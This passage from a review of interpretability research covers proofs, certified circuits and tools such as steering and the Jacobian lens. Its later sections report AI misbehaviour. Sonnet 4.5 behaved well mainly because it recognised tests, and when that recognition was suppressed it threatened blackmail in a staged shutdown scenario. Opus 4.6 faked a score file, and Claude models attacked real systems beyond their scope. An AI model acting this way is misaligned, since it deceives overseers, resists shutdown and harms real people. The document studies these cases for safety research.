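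*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade causal explanations found by any method, because the proofs measure both accuracy and simplicity. But the grade also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. For example, the correction for shared variation doubled the bound in the largest-number task without changing the explanation of the mechanism.

### Estimating from the weights without a proof

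The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on the largest-number task, is developing a less strict alternative to proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposed "heuristic arguments", which treat quantities as independent until there is a reason to think otherwise. For the 100 errors of +1 or −1, such an argument would give a typical total of about 10. If someone then noticed that the errors tend to have the same sign, the estimate would go up. Unlike a proof, the result is a best guess that new information can overturn.

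Heuristic arguments could help with behaviour that is too rare to sample. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) points out that finding a behaviour with probability p may take about 1/p samples, so finding one that occurs once in a billion runs might take a billion samples. It adds that these arguments could apply to networks that have no compact explanation a person could understand.

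ARC's latest results concern networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating a network's average output over random inputs without running the network on any of them. The method, cumulant propagation, follows the distribution of activations through the network using cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones describe how activations vary together, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve.

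A small example shows the calculation. Suppose two independent inputs each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

1. Each input passes through a neuron that computes max(0, x). The neurons' outputs have a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34.
2. The next neuron receives the first output minus twice the second. Its input has a mean of 0.40 − 0.80 = −0.40 and a variance of 0.34 · (1 + 4) = 1.70.
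3. If this input also followed a bell curve, the neuron's average output would be about 0.35.

The true average is about 0.25. The estimate is poor because the distribution of a sum of two terms is far from a bell curve. In a wide layer, each neuron adds up hundreds of terms, so the distribution of the sum is much closer to a bell curve. Tracking higher cumulants corrects much of the remaining error.

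In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions matched the accuracy of sampling with about 1,000 times less arithmetic when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less when there were four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version began to do worse than sampling. Counting arithmetic operations favours the new method, because minor steps that account for few of the operations take up most of the running time in the current code.

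The advantage was greatest for rare events. The method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples require. That many samples would usually include no such event.

A theorem also shows that sampling takes longer than the method by a factor proportional to the network's width, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions and a sufficiently small target error. But the theorem describes the average error over random choices of weights, so it guarantees nothing about any particular network, and training makes weights far from random. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues suggest separating trained weights into a structured part and a random part, which may require a record of the training, but they have not yet shown that this works.

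*Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out ARC's broader hypothesis, the "matching sampling principle". Under this principle, an algorithm that uses a network's structure can always estimate a quantity at least as well as sampling can. If so, someone could, for example, predict how often one chess program beats another without having them play. The principle is a conjecture, and random networks are a favourable case for it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes ARC's eventual plan, which is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

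### Replacing the network with code

Another option is to extract the algorithm a network has learned, write it as ordinary code and verify the code. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that powerful AI should have to meet formal requirements, with AI helping to find the proofs and to understand learned mechanisms. People would not need to trust the system that writes a proof, because even a very intelligent system cannot prove something false.

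Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the extraction step for small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time while updating an internal state. Gross and colleagues describe these networks as two-dimensional and much smaller than their own transformers.

Verifying the extracted program shows that the program is correct, but the network may still behave differently on some inputs. Developers could run the program instead of the network if it captures everything they need. If they want to keep the network, they have to prove that it agrees with the program, and unexplained noise in the weights becomes a problem again.

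### How large the networks are

All of these methods have been limited to networks far smaller than GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters.

| Approach | Largest network | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Compact proofs, largest number | One layer, one attention head, no MLP, up to 20 input numbers | Accuracy over all inputs |
| Compact proofs, modular addition | One-layer transformer with 512 neurons | Error of the MLP's approximation on all inputs |
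| Compact proofs, rearrangements | One hidden layer, 120 possible answers | Accuracy over all inputs |
| Cumulant propagation | Random MLPs with 12 hidden layers of 256 neurons, about 850,000 weights | An estimate of the average output |
| Extraction into code | Two-dimensional recurrent networks | A separate program |

The tasks also have exact definitions of a right answer, which a theorem about accuracy needs. Most of what a language model writes has no formal definition of correctness, so a proof would have to cover some narrower property. Gross and colleagues say it is an open question whether their approach can scale, and that much depends on whether researchers can find faithful explanations of large models.

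## Circuits with certified faithfulness, stability and size

Proofs about accuracy cover a whole network, but other guarantees apply to a circuit within it. They can establish that the circuit agrees with the network throughout a region of inputs, that small changes to the data would not change which components are chosen, or that no smaller circuit would work. Before seeking any of these guarantees, it helps to know how hard it is in principle to find a circuit that meets them.

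### Which circuits are hard to find

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham classified circuit-finding problems by how fast the computation needed to solve them grows with the size of the network. They studied MLPs and treated each neuron as a component. A circuit is locally sufficient if it gives the network's output on a given input after all the other neurons are removed, and globally sufficient if it does so on every possible input.

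Finding a locally sufficient circuit with at most k neurons is NP-complete. You can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it, but nobody knows a fast method for finding one in every network, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. The global problem is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out a disagreement on every possible input. Adolfi and colleagues see this gap between the local and global problems as part of the reason circuits can look faithful on a dataset and fail elsewhere.

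| Problem, for a given input | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of at most k neurons | NP-complete |
| Find at most k neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete |
| Find at most k neurons that carry over another input's answer when patched | NP-complete |
| Find at most k neurons that include at least one from every sufficient circuit | At least as hard as the problems above |
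| Check whether removing up to k neurons from a chosen group ever changes the output | Manageable if the group is small |
| Find neurons that are active on one set of inputs and not on another | Fast |
| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it cannot do without | Fast |

The hard problems stay hard even when the network has few layers. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

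These are worst-case results, and a trained network might have a structure that makes its circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. They also note that researchers can translate the NP-complete problems into logic puzzles for which good solvers exist. The global version of the first problem has no such translation.

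The last problem in the table is easy because a binary search solves it. The search puts the components in any order and removes the first half. If the circuit still works, it removes more, and if not, it removes fewer. It ends where removing one more component breaks the circuit. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, this would take at most 15 tests, but the resulting circuit may still contain thousands of edges that do nothing.

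ACDC, which tests one edge at a time, also runs too fast to solve the hard problems in general. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that it is well suited to this weaker problem. That would explain why its circuits can be useful and still contain unnecessary parts.

### Checking every input in a region

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a forbidden outcome, and tries to prove that no input in the region leads to that outcome. Researchers have mostly used verifiers to show that tiny changes to an image cannot change a classifier's answer. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) used a verifier to check circuits.

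They define two kinds of robustness. A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within a tolerance δ of the network's output for every input z in the region:

|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ

The components outside the circuit are fixed, for example at zero. The region contains every image that differs from one of a few chosen images by at most ε in each pixel.

Patching robustness fixes the circuit's input at a chosen image x and varies everything outside the circuit. The left-out components can take any values that they would have on an input z in the region:

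|circuit(x, with the rest from z) − network(x)| ≤ δ

Suppose a network computes 2·max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1), and the circuit keeps only the first term. At x = 0.9 the second term is zero, so the circuit matches the network. But if the region runs from 0.7 to 1.1, the outputs differ by 0.1 at x = 1.1. With a tolerance of 0.05, the circuit passes the test at 0.9 but isn't input-robust. It isn't patching-robust either, because patching can set the second term to any value from 0 to 0.1 while the circuit's input stays at 0.9.

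A verifier normally checks one network, but these definitions require comparing two. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the network to a copy of its circuit and treat the pair as a single network.

1. To check input robustness, they feed the same input to both halves and fix the left-out components in the copy. The verifier looks for an input at which the two outputs differ by more than δ.
2. To check patching robustness, they give the halves separate inputs. The full network receives z and passes the values of the left-out components to the copy, which receives x. The verifier looks for a z that moves the copy's output too far from the network's output on x.

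Checking both at once takes three copies: one supplies the patched values, one gives the correct output, and one runs the circuit.

### What certification changed in small vision networks

Hadad and colleagues compared two versions of a greedy search. The ordinary version removed a component if the circuit still matched the network on a small batch of images, usually three. The certified version removed it only if the verifier proved input robustness around those images. They ran both on at least 100 batches from each of four datasets: everyday objects (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images for guiding a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet).

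| Dataset | Components in network | Ordinary search: size | Robust | Time | Certified search: size | Robust | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 100% | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 100% | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 100% | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 100% | 180 s |

The 100% figures follow from the design, since the certified search accepts only circuits that pass verification. The failure rate of the ordinary circuits is more informative. On CIFAR-10, more than half of them produced outputs too far from the network's for some input in the region, even though no pixel could change by more than 0.015, which is almost invisible. The certified circuits needed only one to three extra components on average, but finding a single CIFAR-10 circuit took about 50 minutes.

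How well the ordinary circuits do depends on the test. For the three classification datasets, the main test compares only the logit of the correct class, with a tolerance of 2 for CIFAR-10 and MNIST and 5 for GTSRB. It doesn't guarantee that the circuit and the network choose the same class, because another class's logit could change by more. Hadad and colleagues also tried a test on MNIST that required the correct class to stay ahead of the runner-up by at least half the network's original lead. With this test, the ordinary search found robust circuits 73% of the time.

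As the region grows, certified circuits soon need most of the network. When each MNIST pixel could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, they grew to an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons. None of the ordinary circuits was robust over that larger region.

For patching robustness, they compared certified circuits with circuits found by zero and mean ablation. On CIFAR-10, 46.4% of the zero-ablation circuits and 33.3% of the mean-ablation circuits were robust. These percentages exclude the 31% of cases in which the verifier timed out. All three methods kept about 65 of the 72 filters, so we learn little from the circuits about which filters matter.

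The patched values also come from images almost identical to the one the circuit receives, so the left-out components still carry nearly all their information about that image. Ordinary resampling tries to remove that information. In a later experiment, a search that required both kinds of robustness returned an empty circuit, which the researchers excluded from their results. If every component is patched this way, the output may hardly change. A patching certificate over such a small region is therefore weak evidence that the circuit produces the output by itself.

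Neither certificate covers what the components do, because the verifier checked only the circuit's output. For one CIFAR-10 picture of a bird, the certified circuit included a first-layer filter that the ordinary circuit lacked. The filter responded strongly to the lower part of the image, where much of the disturbance was, and the researchers suggest that it may help to stabilise the signal. This is a reasonable guess, but it is based on one image and was not verified.

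### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers usually prefer smaller circuits, but a circuit can be "minimal" in several senses. Hadad and colleagues illustrate four of them with a network of six nodes and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or" (XOR):

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The output combines all six nodes with ⊕. Equal values cancel under ⊕, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is x₂. A circuit counts as faithful here if it gives x₂ for every input.

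| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the circuit | All six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The full network is quasi-minimal because it fails without v₁, although it doesn't need v₆. In the second example, removing v₂ alone leaves v₃ with nothing to cancel it, so the output is wrong. Removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which gives the correct output. The pair v₂ and v₄ computes x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₂ = x₂, which neither node can do alone, but the pair is still twice as large as it needs to be.

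Hadad and colleagues give the first five nodes as an example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. By their definition, those five are also locally minimal, because removing any one of them changes the output. A greedy search on this network therefore removes v₆ and stops at five nodes, regardless of the order it uses or how often it is repeated, even though a single node would have been enough.

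### When greedy removal cannot get stuck

The greedy search gets stuck because a faithful circuit can stop being faithful when a component is added, as happens when v₂ is added to the circuit containing only v₁. A test of faithfulness is monotonic if every circuit containing a faithful circuit is also faithful.

With a monotonic test, one greedy pass always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the final circuit C contained a smaller faithful circuit C′, and let c be a component in C but not in C′. When the search tested c, the circuit still contained all of C, so it would have contained all of C′ even without c. By monotonicity, it would have passed the test without c, and the search would have removed c. But c is in C, so C′ cannot exist.

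Hadad and colleagues prove that requiring input and patching robustness together makes the test monotonic under two conditions. First, the patching region must contain the input region, which is easy to arrange. Second, any activations that two parts of the network can have separately must also be possible together. This second condition is strong. Two neurons that copy the same pixel violate it, because each can be 0 or 1 but one can't be 0 while the other is 1. The guarantee of a subset-minimal circuit holds only for networks that meet this condition or whose faithfulness test is monotonic for some other reason.

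Monotonicity also allows researchers to prove that no circuit below a certain size is faithful. A blocking set is a group of components that no faithful circuit can leave out completely. If the test is monotonic, researchers can check whether a group is a blocking set by removing it from the full network and seeing whether the network fails the test.

Suppose the blocking sets found so far are {a, b}, {b, c} and {d}. Every faithful circuit must contain d, at least one of a and b, and at least one of b and c. The smallest set that meets these conditions is {b, d}, so no faithful circuit has fewer than two components, even if the list of blocking sets is incomplete. If {b, d} passes the faithfulness test, it is a smallest faithful circuit. If it fails, there must be other blocking sets, and finding them may raise the lower limit.

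Choosing the smallest such group is NP-complete, but existing solvers often manage it in practice. The number of groups to check is a bigger problem. For each image, Hadad and colleagues searched the MNIST network for blocking sets of up to three neurons, which took thousands of verifier runs. Some of the greedy circuits matched the lower limit on size, so, assuming monotonicity, no smaller circuit was possible. The binary search was faster but left larger circuits.

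### Circuits that survive changes to the dataset

A verifier can certify a circuit once someone has chosen the images, but other images might have led to a different circuit, and repeated searches often disagree in this way. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee about the choice of components. The guarantee works with any discovery method whose result doesn't depend on the order of the examples.

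1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p.
2. Run the discovery method on the remaining examples and record which components it selects.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Certify a component as "in" if well over a share τ of the runs select it, and as "out" if well over a share τ reject it. Otherwise, abstain and leave it out of the circuit.

Suppose p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, and someone replaces one example. The new example is deleted in 60% of the runs, and these give the same result as before, so the replacement can change at most 40% of the votes. A component with more than 95% of the votes keeps more than 55%, which is still a majority. Two replacements could change up to 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the votes, so the majority would no longer be guaranteed.

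In general, the guarantee covers r additions, deletions or replacements, where r is the largest whole number that satisfies

pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

The method estimates the shares of votes from a sample of runs and allows for sampling error with a statistical margin, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays unchanged within this limit, but their proof shows only that a certified component keeps its majority of the votes, not the 95% needed for certification. If a component falls to 56% of the votes, it still has a majority, but the method would now abstain and drop it from the circuit. The proof does show that a component certified as in cannot become certified as out, or the reverse. It does not cover components on which the method originally abstained.

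The researchers applied the method to vision networks, including ResNet-101, and to GPT-2 small, where the base method was EAP-IG. In the table, size is the share of channels or edges kept, and each kind of circuit is shown at the size that gave its best accuracy.

| Model and test data | Full model | Ordinary circuit: accuracy | Size | Certified circuit: accuracy | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
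| ResNet-101, ImageNet photographs | 78% | 83% | 70% | 95% | 34% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet-A (unusually difficult photographs) | 7% | 60% | 40% | 94% | 34% |
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | 100% | 100% | 30% | 100% | 13% |
| GPT-2 small, longer Mary and John prompts with distractions | 79% | 85% | 30% | 91% | 30% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 100% | 100% | 4% | 100% | 1% |

The vision results are hard to interpret because each circuit was found for one class and tested only on images filed under that class. A "crocodile" circuit that called everything a crocodile would score 100%. Such a bias may explain how a circuit can reach 94% accuracy on photographs where the full model reaches 7%. The ImageNet-O results also suggest it, since the certified circuits named the class under test 98% of the time on images of objects that belong to none of the model's classes. Running the crocodile circuit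 on pictures of other animals would show how much of the gain comes from this bias. Whatever the cause, a circuit that succeeds where the model fails isn't a faithful account of the model.

The smaller language circuits are more persuasive because accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 100%. But the researchers tried nine combinations of p and τ and reported the best one for each task, which gave the certified version more chances to do well.

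The strict threshold itself seems to help. Simple majority voting over the same 1,000 runs, which keeps every component selected in more than half of them, gave less accurate circuits on all five image datasets. But the benefit varies with the architecture. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the peak accuracies of certified and ordinary circuits were within about two percentage points of each other.

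The certified search is also fast when the base method averages separate scores for each example. The researchers computed the scores once and reused them, so 1,000 runs for a ResNet-101 class took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for a single ordinary search. Reusing scores wouldn't work for ACDC, where each decision depends on the edges already removed.

### How far a stability guarantee can stretch

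For ResNet-101, the main results guarantee stability against only one change to a set of 50 images. For GPT-2 small, the guarantees cover between 8 and 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts. The largest guarantee comes from deleting each prompt with probability 0.99, which leaves an average of one prompt per run. The vote then mostly reflects which edges the search selects on single prompts.

At that deletion rate, about 37% of the runs would have no prompts. The formula includes these runs among those that a change to the data cannot affect. If the researchers redrew empty samples, the same reasoning would cover only 33 replaced prompts instead of 59. The largest figures therefore depend on how the search handles an empty dataset.

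Larger datasets avoid the problem. With 50 images per class, ResNet-101 circuits became clearly less accurate when the guarantee had to cover 11 or 59 changes. With 1,000 images, certified circuits did better than ordinary ones even when the guarantee covered 59 changes.

Stability also doesn't ensure faithfulness. A discovery method that always returned the same useless circuit would receive a perfect stability certificate. Anani and colleagues measure how well their circuits perform on test examples, but the guarantee doesn't cover that performance.

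### Certificates for transformers

Stability certificates already work on GPT-2 small because they don't require analysing the network's arithmetic. Faithfulness certificates do require that analysis, and verifiers still have difficulty with transformers. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that both faithfulness certification and proofs of accuracy remain limited to small models, and that they certify behaviour, which doesn't identify a single correct circuit.

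*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) moves this work closer to language models. It designs and modifies small transformers so that claims about their circuits are easier to check. It translates a circuit into constraints for an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. The solver can check whether the circuit makes the same decision as a short symbolic program on every input in a stated domain. It can also check whether each edge is necessary under a chosen ablation, which corresponds to local minimality. When a circuit is too hard to translate, the solver checks a symbolic description of it instead, so the result also depends on how well that description matches the circuit.

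Comparing a circuit with a readable program is closer to checking an explanation than comparing the circuit with the original network. But it only tests whether the circuit and the program make the same decisions, not whether they reach them by the same steps.

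## Evidence from work on deployed models

Proofs and certificates don't yet cover the models people use every day, so the practical test of interpretability work on them is whether it has helped anyone find or fix a fault. The best-known success used a method other than circuit tracing.

### A model that recognised its tests

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour, and the rate of such behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's interpretability team weakened this recognition by changing the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

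The technique is called steering. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes how the team took the difference between the activations on two prompts, one like "you're in a test" and one like "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it as the model worked:

v = h(test prompt) − h(real-user prompt)

h′ = h − c · v

Here h is an activation and c sets the strength of the change. If the two prompts give activations of (3, 1) and (1, 1), then v is (2, 0). With c = 1, an activation of (2.5, 4) becomes (0.5, 4). The first component, which distinguishes tests from real use, shrinks, and the second stays the same.

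This is better evidence than a single striking transcript, because it compares the same model on the same tests with and without one change. But subtracting any large vector can disturb a model, so the 8% is evidence of hidden misbehaviour only if random vectors of the same size have much less effect. Steering also removed only part of the problem, so 8% isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave with real users. The result also doesn't show how the model recognises a test or how that recognition changes its behaviour.

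### Reading concepts with the Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, a way to read some of the concepts in a model's activations without tracing a circuit (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). The lens lists words that an activation tends to make the model output, either immediately or later in the text.

To build the lens for layer ℓ, the researchers measure how a small change to the residual stream at position t affects the last layer's residual stream at t and every later position t′. These rates of change form a matrix called a Jacobian. The researchers average it over positions and 1,000 prompts, then apply the model's usual output steps:

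J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ) )

W_U is the unembedding matrix, norm is the usual rescaling applied before it, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and reads a middle layer as if it were the last one, which produces meaningless words when applied to early layers.

Averaging across prompts separates a general tendency to say a word from effects that occur in only one context. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score of "spider" by 3, 2 and 4 on three prompts. A push in another direction raises it by 9 on the first prompt but lowers it by 5 and 4 on the others. The averages are 3 and 0, so the lens associates only the first direction with "spider".

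Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a research summary, describes several tests of whether the model uses what the lens displays. In one, Claude silently chose a sport and the lens displayed "Soccer". When the researchers replaced the "Soccer" pattern with an equally strong "Rugby" pattern, Claude named rugby. This evidence is fairly weak, since the method selects patterns because they make the model say certain words.

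A test with an intermediate step is more convincing. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered "8", and the lens displayed "spider" partway through. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to "6". Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. As with the swap from Texas to California, these changes require a later step to use the new concept.

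The lens misses a great deal, however. The "J-space", the set of activations that a few of the lens's word directions can add up to, accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed its most active contents, multi-step reasoning fell to near zero, but the model still wrote fluently and found facts in passages about as well as before. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space changed the language Claude named, but Claude still continued a Spanish passage in Spanish. The model must therefore also carry information about the language in a form the swap doesn't affect.

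The basic lens has entries only for single tokens, and its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) compared a concept's rank in the lens's list with its weight in the J-space. The rank correlation was only 0.24, and the weight was exactly zero in 90.9% of activations. A result about the J-space may therefore not apply to every word near the top of the lens's list.

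In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens. It groups similar activations, fits a separate Jacobian to each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In Anthropic's tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

### What a model represents when it misbehaves

Researchers also used the lens to study test awareness in Sonnet 4.5. In a staged scenario, the model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 never tried blackmail, but the lens displayed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When researchers switched off the patterns for such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Anthropic concludes that the model may have behaved well partly because it suspected a test. This agrees with the steering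 result, though switching off many related patterns could also have had other effects.

Internal evidence can also help explain misbehaviour that researchers have already found. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. This could have been a misunderstanding of the task or a deliberate attempt to fake the result. The lens displayed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values, and "realistic" in the sentence where it decided to make the edit. Anthropic reads "realistic" as a likely sign that the model was trying to make the numbers look plausible.

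These readings favour deliberate fabrication over an innocent mistake, but they don't settle the question. "Data manipulation" is also an ordinary term for editing data, so it could appear during honest work. Researchers could test whether the concept affected the model's choice by switching off the pattern and checking whether the model still edits the file. They would also need to know how often the term appears when a model edits a file for a good reason.

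That rate is especially important for monitoring. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 edits are dishonest, and a warning word appears in 90% of the dishonest edits and 5% of the honest ones. A monitor that flags every edit containing the word would flag 90 dishonest edits and 495 honest ones. Only about 15% of its warnings would be correct, which a case study of one dishonest edit couldn't show.

Models with a known fault allow a better comparison. Anthropic's researchers applied the lens to a model trained to write subtly sabotaged code. When the model was given an ordinary coding request, the lens displayed "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" at the start of the response. It displayed nothing similar for an unmodified model. The difference shows that the lens can detect the effects of this training. A fault that developers didn't plant may be harder to detect.

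Another method describes activations in whole sentences instead of single words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in text and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings in other ways. During the Opus 4.6 audit, they used the descriptions to find cases where the model represented its situation as a test but didn't write this down.

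They also ran a benchmark in which AI agents had to find out what was wrong with an intentionally misaligned model. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than the baselines, and sometimes succeeded without seeing the model's training data. This is stronger evidence of usefulness than the audit, because it measures what the tool adds.

### Investigating a real incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network while the model had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Investigators wanted to know whether the model really thought its targets were part of the simulation.

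The institute's own researchers, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), studied this through the model's behaviour and written reasoning in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They recreated the test and asked the model about its scope. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

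The written reasoning therefore doesn't reliably show why the model acted, and asking the model directly doesn't establish what it believed during the attack. Lindsey says investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and lists this incident among those his team has worked on. Internal evidence could help, but it would have to show whether the model believed the targets were simulated or used that claim as an excuse.

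Researchers don't always discover a problem through interpretability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. Anthropic's first search of transcripts found three of them. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first stage of this scan flagged. The wider search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

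### Two laboratories change their priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it was moving away from near-complete reverse engineering. Nanda, who leads the team, cites work on Sonnet 4.5 as an example of useful research that involved no ambitious reverse engineering. The team now uses "proxy tasks", which have measurable results and stand in for a larger goal. For example, making a current model stop suspecting that it is being tested stands in for doing the same with future models.

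The change also came from disappointment with sparse autoencoders. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on them and at first measured how well they reconstructed activations, which didn't establish how useful they were. The team had predicted that classifiers built from the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Nanda says the autoencoders are useful for finding explanations that nobody had thought of. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, simple probes and steering vectors work better.

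In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that individual neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Analysis of the neurons also suggested that most of the "unlearning" methods tested hid hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. A test that checks only whether the model still gives dangerous answers could miss this.

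Anthropic's team announced its own change a year after Google DeepMind's. Lindsey writes that the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less useful. OpenAI has also reported this decline, finding GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team still does basic research, but it studies models at several levels of abstraction instead of always starting from their smallest parts.

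### The case for ambitious interpretability

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, still defends, as a long-term bet, the older goal of finding circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Gao expects deeper understanding to carry over better when models change. For example, a vector that weakens test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 may fail in the next model, and without an account of the mechanism, researchers may not know why or even notice.

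This argument is plausible, but so far little evidence from large models supports it. Google DeepMind's team objects that researchers can easily fool themselves without a task that shows whether they are making progress, though it doesn't claim that ambitious work is useless or should stop. Gao's work measures progress by circuit size, but small circuits can still be unfaithful. If Cammarata is right that ordinary neurons are mostly legible, one obstacle is smaller than the field had assumed.

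Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, criticised the new approach for a different reason. He argues that judging research by its expected impact within about ten years steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Others replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, which can substantially reduce the risks from AI even if nobody solves the whole problem. The historical examples don't settle this, because they leave out the curiosity-driven work that led nowhere.

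Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubted mechanistic interpretability long before either laboratory changed course. He left it out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems and considers its disappointing results foreseeable. His main argument is that large networks are complex systems, which people can't reduce to a short account of their parts. His argument is a reason to doubt complete explanations, but not tools like steering, which don't need them.

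The two sides also expect different levels of assurance from interpretability. Gao aims for explanations complete enough to support claims about how a mechanism will behave in new situations. Nanda thinks the field has focused too narrowly on understanding a model so fully that "we can say for sure there's no deception", and says interpretability is "not a silver bullet". Monitoring with the Jacobian lens can't provide that certainty. A suspicious word in the lens's output gives investigators a reason to look further, but the absence of one may only mean that the relevant computation happened in a part of the model the lens can't read.

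Nanda instead suggests preparing for cases where someone catches a model doing something alarming, such as putting a security flaw into important monitoring code. The developers would need to establish rigorously whether the model was confused or acted deliberately. They could trust a tool for this if, in tests where researchers already know the answer, it distinguished confused models from deliberately harmful ones better than simply questioning the model.
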